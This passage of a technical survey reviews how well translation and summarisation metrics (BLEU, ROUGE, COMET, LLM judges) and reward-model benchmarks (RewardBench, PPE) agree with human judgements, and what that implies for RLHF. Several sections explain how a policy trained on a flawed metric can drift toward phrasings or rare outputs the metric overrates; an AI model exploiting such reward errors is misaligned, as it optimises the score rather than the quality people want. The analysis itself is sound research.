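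- Accuracy on a test set should not guarantee a good training signal. The fault that affects one output in a thousand lowers pairwise accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points, too little for any ordinary benchmark to detect, yet it wipes out the gain from choosing among 10,000 candidates. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that existing benchmark scores correlate only weakly with the performance of the policies that result.

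## How well metrics have agreed with human judges

### BLEU's first test

*BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, presented the original evidence for the BLEU metric. It used five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three by commercial systems and two by human translators, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated 50 sentences from each set on a scale from 1 to 5. BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings, which covered only fluency and readability, and at 0.96 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

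These figures are less impressive than they look, because the five sets fell into two groups. The machines' BLEU scores ran from 0.05 to 0.09 and the humans' were 0.19 and 0.26, so a metric could get a high correlation mainly by scoring humans above machines. BLEU also ranked the three machines in the same order as the raters did, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) later showed that a few outlying systems often make a metric look more trustworthy than it is. Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to match human judgments of single sentences, and relied on its errors cancelling out over a whole test set.

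BLEU failed prominently in the 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by NIST, the US standards agency. Human raters ranked one of the seven entries first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) examined why. In one sentence, the reference translation read that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference. The top-rated entry had "will not attend", which the raters liked but which earned no credit under BLEU. The entry that BLEU ranked second garbled the sentence but matched more single words in the reference.

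Callison-Burch and colleagues also showed how little BLEU constrains word order. One of their example translations, with 18 tokens and 10 matching word pairs, breaks into eight chunks that can go in any order without losing a match. At least 8! = 40,320 versions therefore score as well as the original, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken".

For the entry that BLEU misjudged, English speakers had chosen among machine-generated phrases and edited the result. The other six entries all came from statistical systems of the same type. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in how much meaning the raters thought the translations kept. Without the human-edited entry, it accounted for 87%. In a second test, BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, compared with two statistical systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded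 that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, but not for comparing systems that work in different ways.

### ROUGE and BERTScore on summaries

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gave summarisation metrics a comparable test much later. Sixteen neural models summarised 100 news articles, and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency, and relevance. The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely several metrics' rankings of the models agreed with the experts' rankings when each article had 11 reference summaries.

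| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A tau of 0.07 means ordering about 54% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. The last row measures the length of the passages a summary copies from the article. It isn't a quality metric, yet it tracks factual consistency better than any metric above it in the table. Among other versions of those metrics, only ROUGE-3 (0.71) and BERTScore's recall (0.66) did better. A summary that copies whole sentences rarely gets facts wrong, so copying may also explain some of ROUGE's agreement with judges on consistency. Fabbri and colleagues suggest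 something similar, noting that most of the models did little rewriting.

ROUGE did better in a study of 25 summarisation systems on the same collection of news articles. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) broke each reference summary into about ten short facts and asked crowd workers which of them each system's summary contained. ROUGE-2 was the best metric overall. On older data from 2008 and 2009, the best metrics had been MoverScore, which is related to BERTScore, and a measure of how much the distributions of word pairs in two texts differ.

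The results of the two 2020 studies differ partly because their judges answered different questions. Counting how many of a reference's facts appear in a summary is similar to how ROUGE counts matching words, but coherence depends on how sentences follow one another, which ROUGE doesn't measure. A metric's agreement with people therefore depends on the systems being evaluated, the kind of text and the question the judges answer.

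### The rise of learned metrics

WMT has tested translation metrics since 2008. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) averages WMT's published system-level correlations with human judgments across language pairs. In 2019, the average was 0.91 for BLEU and 0.95 for chrF. In 2020, it was 0.84 for BLEU and 0.91 for ESIM, a neural metric trained on human ratings. BLEU did not beat chrF in any year, yet the paper cites a survey in which 98.8% of machine translation papers used BLEU.

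They also ran their own, much larger test at Microsoft, with 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems. Bilingual raters scored translations against the source, without seeing a reference. The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy in per cent, first for all pairs of systems and then for pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs (p < 0.05) | 1,176 pairs (p < 0.001) |
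|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| COMET without a reference | 83.2 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| BLEURT | 80.0 | 93.8 | 98.2 |
| BERTScore | 78.3 | 92.2 | 97.4 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

COMET agreed with human judges almost as well without a reference translation as with one, which is encouraging for reward models, since they don't have a reference either. The ranking of metrics also stayed much the same for languages that WMT's ratings didn't cover and for parliamentary debates instead of news, so COMET's lead did not come only from training on similar material.

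Learned metrics still led in 2024, although this pattern did not hold in the 2025 competition. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 metrics with ratings by professional translators and other trained raters, mostly of translations by large language models. Each metric's final score averaged its system-level and segment-level accuracy over three language pairs. A weighted combination of existing metrics scored highest at 0.725, followed by that year's version of MetricX (0.721) and by XCOMET (0.719). A 2022 version of COMET scored 0.688, BERTScore 0.617 and chrF 0.608. BLEU came 23rd with 0.589.

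### Why averages agree better than single outputs

Two of the three metrics below BLEU were controls. One took only the source as input and the other only the reference, so each gave every translation of a sentence the same score. WMT's segment-level measure gives credit for correctly predicted ties, so the controls' score equaled the share of pairs that the human raters had tied. For English to German, that was 42.9%, compared with 43.1% for BLEU and 53.0% for XCOMET. At the system level, the controls scored 41%, BLEU 74% and XCOMET 91%. BLEU was useful for comparing English-to-German systems but almost useless for choosing the better of two translations of a sentence.

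Other studies find the same gap between system-level and segment-level agreement. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one COMET model on WMT's 2023 English-to-German data. The model ordered 88.5% of system pairs as human judges did, but its correlation with human scores on individual segments was only 0.27.

Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose system A's translation of every sentence is 0.2 points better than system B's, and a metric's error on each comparison is random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The metric scores A's translation of a given sentence higher only 54% of the time. Over 500 sentences, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks to 2/√500, or 0.09 points, and the metric ranks A above B 99% of the time.

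Suppose the same metric also has a consistent bias of 0.3 points per sentence towards B, which averaging can't remove. It then picks A's translation 48% of the time on a single sentence, but ranks A first only 13% of the time over 500 sentences. This may have happened to MoverScore in the study by Bhandari and colleagues. For systems that build summaries by copying sentences, its correlation with human judgments was 0.74 when comparing summaries of the same article, but only 0.05 when comparing the systems' average scores. If the systems were close in overall quality, small consistent biases would be enough to put them in the wrong order.

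Training depends on segment-level agreement, because each update favours the candidates that scored higher than others for the same input. The reasons *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* gives for testing metrics at this level include their use in choosing among candidates and in fine-tuning models on the chosen ones.

Random errors would mostly slow training, because they would cancel out over many updates much as they do over a test set. But a metric gives the same text the same score every time and tends to make similar errors on similar texts. If it overrates a certain phrasing, repeated updates will push the policy towards that phrasing. High system-level agreement with human judges is therefore weak evidence that a metric would make a good reward.

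A third control in the 2024 competition suggests where such errors might come from. It was a network trained on human ratings that took only the translation as input, so it could not check whether the translation was faithful to the source. For English to German, it still agreed with raters better at the segment level than the 2022 COMET model, which can make that check (51.7% against 48.2%), presumably by recognising fluent text. A translation system trained on such a metric would not be rewarded for preserving the meaning of the source.

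### Doubts about the human standard

All these figures rest on the assumption that human ratings are correct. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption by having professional translators re-rate outputs from WMT's 2020 competition. The translators marked errors under the MQM scheme, and each segment received three ratings. WMT's original ratings for Chinese to English came from crowd workers, who compared each translation with a reference. Those for English to German came from a mix of researchers and translators.

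The experts ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. In the original Chinese-to-English ranking, a human translation had come last of nine. The second-place system in that ranking dropped to ninth of ten under the experts, and the original and expert rankings of Chinese-to-English systems were negatively correlated. For English to German, a translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible rose from tenth place to third. Freitag and colleagues think this supports the view that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

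Professional translators who gave only a score from 0 to 6 ranked the systems similarly to those who marked errors, so the raters' expertise seems to matter more than the rating method. But experts also differ in how harshly they rate. For Chinese to English, the harshest of the six MQM raters gave 26% more penalty points than average, and the most lenient gave 29% fewer.

The new ratings also raised the metrics' average system-level Kendall correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 for English to German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. Almost all the metrics agreed with the experts better than the original human ratings did. But the German figures rest on only seven systems, and the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16 when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, which the experts liked best and the metrics tended to underrate.

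Experts and crowd workers also disagree about summaries. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers rate each summary in addition to the experts, and the correlation between the crowd workers' average scores and the experts' was close to zero. The crowd workers gave a summary similar marks on all four qualities, even when the experts saw large differences. The experts' agreement with one another was low at first, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.71 after they saw one another's scores and reconsidered the disputed cases.

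Preference labels for reward models raise the same problem. They often come from paid raters who must judge quickly, on subjects they may not know well. If those raters favour answers that are easy to check or sound fluent, the reward model will learn to do so too. Its accuracy on held-out labels won't reveal the fault, because the same kind of rater supplied them. The metrics' record is somewhat reassuring about random mistakes. Some metrics in the 2020 competition were trained on earlier WMT ratings, and a model trained on many noisy labels can be more reliable than the individual raters, although adding labels doesn't remove a preference the raters share.

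### How large a difference must be to matter

Even a metric that usually ranks systems correctly is of little use when their scores are close. In the Microsoft data, BLEU scored the wrong system higher in 203 of the 1,717 pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. The median gap in those 203 pairs was 1.3 BLEU points, though researchers had long treated gaps of one or two points as reliable.

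The organisers of WMT's 2024 metrics competition estimated how large a gap between two systems' metric scores has to be before human judges are likely to rate the systems significantly differently. They tested each pair of systems for a significant difference in MQM ratings, then fitted a curve that gives the probability of such a difference for any gap in a metric's scores. For an 80% probability, the gap in BLEU had to be 5.4 points for English to German, 11 for English to Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese. COMET's thresholds varied much less between languages, at 0.018, 0.017 and 0.021 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

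The Spanish figure for BLEU is unreliable. When the organisers left out one system at a time and predicted its comparisons from the rest, the precision of the predictions ranged from 0 to 100%. The German figure is more reliable, with a range of 67 to 100%.

These thresholds concern what people can detect, not whether a metric's own result is stable. For English to German, a gap of about 1 BLEU point already had an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU itself. A gap of 3 points would therefore probably reappear on a new test set, but professional translators might find no clear difference in quality. A reward model's average score can likewise rise by a statistically significant amount during training without any improvement that people would notice.

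### Outputs that nobody had optimised

A correlation study can show which of two metrics better matches human judgments of a given kind of system, and how far to trust a difference in scores. These studies have mostly sampled outputs that nobody had optimised against the metric being tested. In the exceptions, the optimisation was fairly mild. Developers of most of the NIST entries had used BLEU to set the weights of their systems' components, and a few of the summarisation models in SummEval had been trained partly on ROUGE rewards.

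A metric used to choose which systems people evaluate can look more accurate than it is, even if no system was trained on it. Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models were worth a human evaluation. When Kocmi and colleagues compared successive versions of Microsoft's own systems, BLEU was the most accurate metric, at 99.4%, with COMET at 98.1%. On comparisons with other companies' systems, which BLEU had not filtered, BLEU fell to 90.7% and COMET stayed at 98.4%. The developers had probably rejected models that people would have preferred but BLEU scored lower, so BLEU's mistakes were missing from the data. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since nobody rated the rejected models, and the filtered pairs may have been easier for every metric.

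Ordinary samples also contain few of a metric's rarest errors. Suppose one output in 100,000 has a feature that wrongly gives it a very high score. A study of 20 systems on 500 sentences covers 10,000 outputs, so it has only about a 10% chance of including such an output. A policy trained on the metric could still learn to produce such outputs often.

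## How agreement changed as systems improved and texts changed

BLEU's formula has hardly changed since 2002, but its agreement with human judges has gone up and down. Mathur and colleagues cite a review of WMT results for English and German from 2006 to 2016, in which BLEU's correlation with human scores differed every year. The correlation was low for most years up to 2012, possibly because the competitions included strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. By 2016, few such systems took part. In the late 2010s, when most entries were neural networks, most metrics correlated well with human ratings.

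We should therefore expect reward models to agree less with human judgments when all the texts being compared are good. Better systems alone don't always make metrics less reliable.

### Agreement among the best systems

The best-known evidence for such a fall comes from the 2019 WMT competition. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma et al., 2019) sorted the translation systems by human rating and calculated each metric's correlation with the ratings, first for all the systems and then for smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. With all systems included, the leading metrics reached correlations of around 0.9. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as the weaker systems dropped out. With only the top four left, it was close to zero or negative.

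This seems to be a problem for anyone trying to improve a strong system, who has to compare it with others nearly as good. But Mathur and colleagues re-examined the data and doubted that the systems' quality caused the fall in correlation. If it had, the fall should have been clearest in the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. The correlation did fall in both directions between German and English, but it held steady for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

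Dropping systems also shrinks the sample, which makes a correlation less stable. To hold the sample size constant, Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for a moving window of four systems of neighbouring quality, from the worst four to the best four. For German to English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of 1 with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems. Across language pairs, the correlations showed no consistent trend with quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve.

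Four systems are certainly too few to give a reliable correlation. If a metric has no relationship to quality and both sets of scores are normally distributed, a sample of four is equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1. Even if the true correlation is 0.57, about one sample in six will show a negative one. Mathur and colleagues also mention a study of single sentences in which metrics distinguished better between good translations than between bad ones, the opposite of the feared pattern.

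### Outlying systems

The high correlations for the full set of systems may depend on one or two very bad systems, to which almost any metric gives a low score. Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units based on the typical distance, and removed as outliers the systems more than 2.5 units away. The table shows correlations before and after the removal for BLEU, the learned metric ESIM, and YiSi-2, which compares a translation directly with its source.

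| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| German to English | 16 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

For English to German, YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from the outliers. Removing them also revealed a difference between BLEU and ESIM, which had looked almost equally good. For Gujarati to English, correlations rose when the outlier was removed, because most metrics had scored it too high. An outlier can therefore reveal a serious error in a metric as well as hide its weaknesses, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

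### What a narrower range does by itself

Removing the weak systems leaves systems that are closer together in quality. This lowers a correlation even if the metric works exactly as well as before. If r is the correlation over the full range of systems, and the spread (standard deviation) of quality shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the new correlation is:

r_new = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

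The formula assumes that the metric's errors are independent of quality and stay the same size. At r = 0.90, quality accounts for 0.81 of the variance in the metric's scores and error for 0.19. If the spread of quality shrinks to a third, its variance shrinks to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09. Quality then accounts for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.19), or 32%, of the variance, and the correlation falls to the square root of 0.32, about 0.57. The last column below gives the corresponding pairwise accuracy, assuming normally distributed scores.

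| Spread of quality | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 86% |
| One half | 0.72 | 76% |
| One third | 0.57 | 69% |
| One tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.57 is therefore not evidence that a metric has stopped working. But it matters to anyone using the metric to choose between two systems of similar quality, because they will now choose the wrong one 31% of the time instead of 14%. The same would happen with a reward model if training made a policy's responses to a prompt more similar in quality.

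The formula also implies that a narrower range lowers every metric's correlation but never changes their order. If two metrics swap places, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, something other than the range must have changed.

The calculation treats human scores as exact, but they aren't. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a test in which ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts in Chinese or English. On average, an annotator put only 54.7% of pairs in the same order as a group of experts did, even though the experts had produced their scores by revising the annotators' scores. When translations are this hard for people to rank, even a perfect metric can agree poorly with a single person's ratings.

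### Summaries

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, changed the usual test of summarisation metrics in two ways. They calculated each system's metric score from the full test set instead of only the summaries that people had judged, which made the estimates more precise. They also compared only pairs of systems whose metric scores differ by the small amounts common in practice. On those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was close to zero.

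Much of this would be expected of any metric. If a metric's correlation with quality is 0.90 and two systems' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring system is better only about 56% of the time. The result of Deutsch and colleagues therefore shows that the high correlations in earlier studies came from easier comparisons than the ones researchers were using ROUGE to make, not that ROUGE had become worse.

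*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared news summaries from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, with those from systems trained on large summarisation datasets. GPT-3 received only a description of the task. People overwhelmingly preferred its summaries, but neither reference-based nor reference-free metrics could evaluate them reliably.

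The difference in quality was obvious to readers, so a narrow range of quality can't explain the result here. The more likely cause is that GPT-3 wrote a different kind of summary. A system trained on a dataset learns the length, wording and habits of its reference summaries, and ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that resemble them. GPT-3 wasn't trained on those references, so it could write a better summary that shared fewer words with them. BLEU had underrated rule-based translation systems in 2005 for much the same reason. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that ROUGE agreed with people less often on summaries by models trained on human feedback.

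Resemblance to a reference doesn't account for the failure of the reference-free metrics, though, and those are the closer precedent for reward models.

### The 2025 reversal

The 2025 WMT competition overturned a ranking that had held for years. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and LLM judges with human ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. Agreement is measured by soft pairwise accuracy at the system level and by accuracy with tie calibration at the segment level. YiSi-1 is related to BERTScore. TASER-Ref is an LLM judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a reference translation.

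| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding similarity | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Overlap metric | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Overlap metric | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
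| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Output-only control | Learned, no source or reference | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Source-only control | Learned, never sees the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

On the average of the two levels, COMET-22 was well ahead of chrF and BLEU in 2024 but behind both in 2025. CometKiwi, the learned metric in the table most similar in design to a reward model, ranked systems barely better than a control that had no access to their translations. MetricX-25 uses a larger and newer network than COMET-22 but did no better at the system level.

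At the segment level, COMET-22 and BLEU were nearly equal, at 0.539 and 0.543. COMET-22 fell behind mostly when scores were averaged over whole systems, which suggests that its errors consistently favoured some systems over others. Tuning may be one source of such a bias. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics, COMET-22 matched BLEU but still trailed chrF and GPT-4.1.

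LLM judges showed the opposite pattern, with high system-level agreement and low segment-level agreement, perhaps partly because their scoring was coarse. As in 2024, the source-only control's accuracy of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the human raters tied. Random scores without ties would order half of the remaining pairs correctly, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 reached only 0.352, so it probably gave both texts in many pairs the same score, which counts as an error whenever the human raters saw a difference. Such ties do little harm to an average over many texts, but in training they would provide no signal for favouring one output over another.

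### Possible causes

Lavie and colleagues call the success of the older metrics surprising and say that it needs further analysis. They suggest several possible causes:

- An automatic difficulty estimator had selected source texts that are hard to translate.
- The segments were as long as paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them.
- The competition covered more languages than before, and the quality of the translations varied more widely.

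The longer segments could have hurt COMET-22 in particular, because it learned from the ratings of the 2017 to 2019 competitions, when each segment was a single sentence. The wider range of quality should have made ranking easier for every metric, so it doesn't explain why the learned ones fell behind. The choice of texts for human rating may also have helped the overlap metrics. To save effort, raters saw only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Differences in wording may be unusually informative on those inputs.

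The choice of agreement measure did not cause this. When Lavie and colleagues replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, chrF scored 0.783 and COMET-22 0.701, almost the same as before.

The quality of the references mattered more. In five language pairs, including English to Estonian and English to Icelandic, human raters placed the reference above every system. In three others, it ranked in the middle, such as between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese. Average system-level agreement was lower in those three pairs than in the other five, by 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but only 0.043 for COMET-22. Agreement also fell by 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which saw no reference, so a small part of the decline may come from the languages themselves. Several other judges without references did better on these three pairs, by as much as 0.20.

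Once a system translates better than the person who wrote the reference, a reference-based metric becomes less valid, because further improvement can move the system's output away from the reference and lower its score. Reward models don't have this weakness, although the raters whose preferences train them could fall behind the policy in a similar way.

Some systems also answered in the wrong language, dialect or script, an error that metrics had rarely had to handle. Several translated into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify catastrophic translations, meaning those that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They scored each metric by F1, which combines the precision and recall of its warnings. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 49% for MetricX-25 and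 42% for COMET-22. The automatic filter had found no major problem with these translations, so they had gone on to the human raters.

### The 2026 results

Part of the reversal recurred in the 2026 competition, under different conditions. *Hy-MT3* includes some of the official results, averaged over eight translation directions. System-level agreement is again measured by soft pairwise accuracy. Segment-level agreement has a new measure, the Pearson correlation between differences in human scores and differences in metric scores for pairs of translations that the raters saw on the same screen.

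| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

chrF beat COMET-22 at the system level for the second year in a row, so the 2025 result was not a fluke of one test set. At the segment level, COMET-22 regained a very small lead. XCOMET, which had been among the three best metrics in 2024, came behind BERTScore at the system level. LLM judges now led at both levels, and by a wide margin on segments. The two in the table worked without a reference, so the lack of one can't be what held CometKiwi back.

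The organisers changed much of the test between the two years, so the higher figures don't mean that metrics improved. According to the task description, WMT26 (2026), the references came from people correcting machine translations or from automatic generation and selection, whereas translators had written the 2025 references from scratch. A corrected machine translation may share wording with the translations being scored, which could affect overlap metrics more than others. Four of the eight translation directions, including English to Northern Sámi, were not in the 2025 competition.

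The raters also worked differently, seeing three translations of a text at once in a contrastive version of Error Span Annotation. Garland and Berger (2026), who entered a low-cost LLM judge in the competition, noted beforehand in *Pterodactyl* that participants couldn't know how the new ratings would differ from the old ones. Seeing translations side by side may make raters' comparisons more consistent, which would raise every metric's measured agreement.

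### Unfamiliar subject matter

Agreement can also change when the systems stay the same but the texts cover a new subject. Lavie and colleagues cite earlier work showing that trained metrics do worse in domains (kinds of text) absent from their training data. They add that these metrics tend to score translations into less widely used languages lower and less consistently. But studies of new domains often also use new translation systems and new raters, so a change in agreement could come from any of the three.

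Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, removed this ambiguity by using the same six translation systems and, within each of three language pairs, the same annotators to compare news, a familiar domain for metrics because of WMT data, with two unfamiliar technical domains. The annotators produced 18,800 error annotations. Much of the metrics' apparent robustness in the new domains, where segment-level agreement reached up to 0.69, disappeared once the study accounted for disagreement among annotators. In the chemical domain, the metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.96.

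Raw agreement can hide a failure because it depends on the raters as well as on the metric. If the raters' errors are random, the correlation that a study observes is:

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variance in human scores that reflects real differences in quality. Suppose a metric's correlation with true quality is 0.90 on news, where the raters' reliability is 0.5. Its observed correlation with the human scores is then 0.64. If its correlation with true quality drops to 0.67 on chemistry texts, but the raters' reliability there is 0.9, the observed correlation is again 0.64, even though the metric is much worse on the chemistry texts.

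Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with each other on the same texts. Developers of reward models could make the same comparison by having several raters label each pair of responses. They would need to repeat this on the policy's latest outputs, because a test set becomes outdated as the models that wrote its responses do.

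## What reward-model benchmarks predict about trained models

Reward-model benchmarks, like the agreement studies that translation researchers run at WMT, compare automatic scores with trusted judgements on a fixed set of texts. But developers of reward models mainly want to know how good a language model will become if they train it on the scores. Several research groups have tested whether benchmarks predict this by training language models on different reward models and comparing the results with benchmark scores. They found that benchmarks predict the results of best-of-n selection fairly well. For reinforcement learning, benchmarks can identify very bad reward models but are much less useful for choosing among good ones.

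### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures the pairwise accuracy of reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Many of the pairs differ in ways people can check. In the coding pairs, for example, the worse response has a bug, and in some of the "Chat Hard" pairs it is a polished answer to a slightly different question. Lambert and colleagues wanted such pairs because annotators disagree so often in older preference datasets that reward models reach at most 60 to 70% accuracy on them.

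The best open reward model on the benchmark's early leaderboard scored 89.0. *Think Twice* (2025) lists a later one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, at 93.8, a score that left little room to measure further progress.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, so developers are unlikely to have trained or tested on them. In five of the six domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. These domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on the question, and obeying precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth, Ties, has prompts with several equally good answers.

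Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, fell from 93.8 to 75.8. Part of this drop comes from the change in format, since picking the best of four responses is harder than ordering a pair. If errors are normally distributed, a reward model that orders 93.8% of pairs correctly will pick the best of four about 86% of the time, which accounts for roughly 8 of the 18 points. Harder material probably accounts for most of the rest. The same model scored 40.3% on precise instructions, though with 160 prompts the sampling error is about four points.

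Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated more strongly for these models than for other developers' models. The researchers suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench, in which case its scores would overstate how good those models are.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues first tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it performs best-of-n selection. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The prompts came from seven existing tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the choices was 0.87.

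When stronger language models generated the 16 responses, so many were correct that the reward model's choice among them revealed little about the reward model. Translation metrics look worse on the best systems for the same reason, because the outputs differ less in quality.

For reinforcement learning, they trained the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), once with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each trained model's scores over nine tasks. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before PPO. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. In its second column, "Skywork" and "Tulu" are collections of preference data.

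| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

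The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing responses, but training on it barely improved the policy. Another reward model scored 18 points lower on the benchmark than the model in the second row and produced a policy almost as good. Across the 14 reward models that scored above 49, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, mainly because the models built from Llama scored highest and produced the worst policies.

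Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to reward models that were built from a different model than the policy, or whose preference data covered different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in starting model did more damage, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. But only three of the 17 reward models were built from Llama, so it isn't clear how general the effect is. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

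### A test with human votes

The results after PPO came from automatic tests of skills. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained models instead. They first built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two kinds of data:

- 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 chatbots and more than 121 languages.
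- 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Each prompt has 32 responses from the same language model, some right and some wrong.

PPE computes 12 measures over 12 domains. Seven compare a reward model with the human votes in seven categories of prompt. They include accuracy on single pairs and how well the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots matches the voters' ranking. The other five use five existing sets of problems to test whether the reward model can find correct answers.

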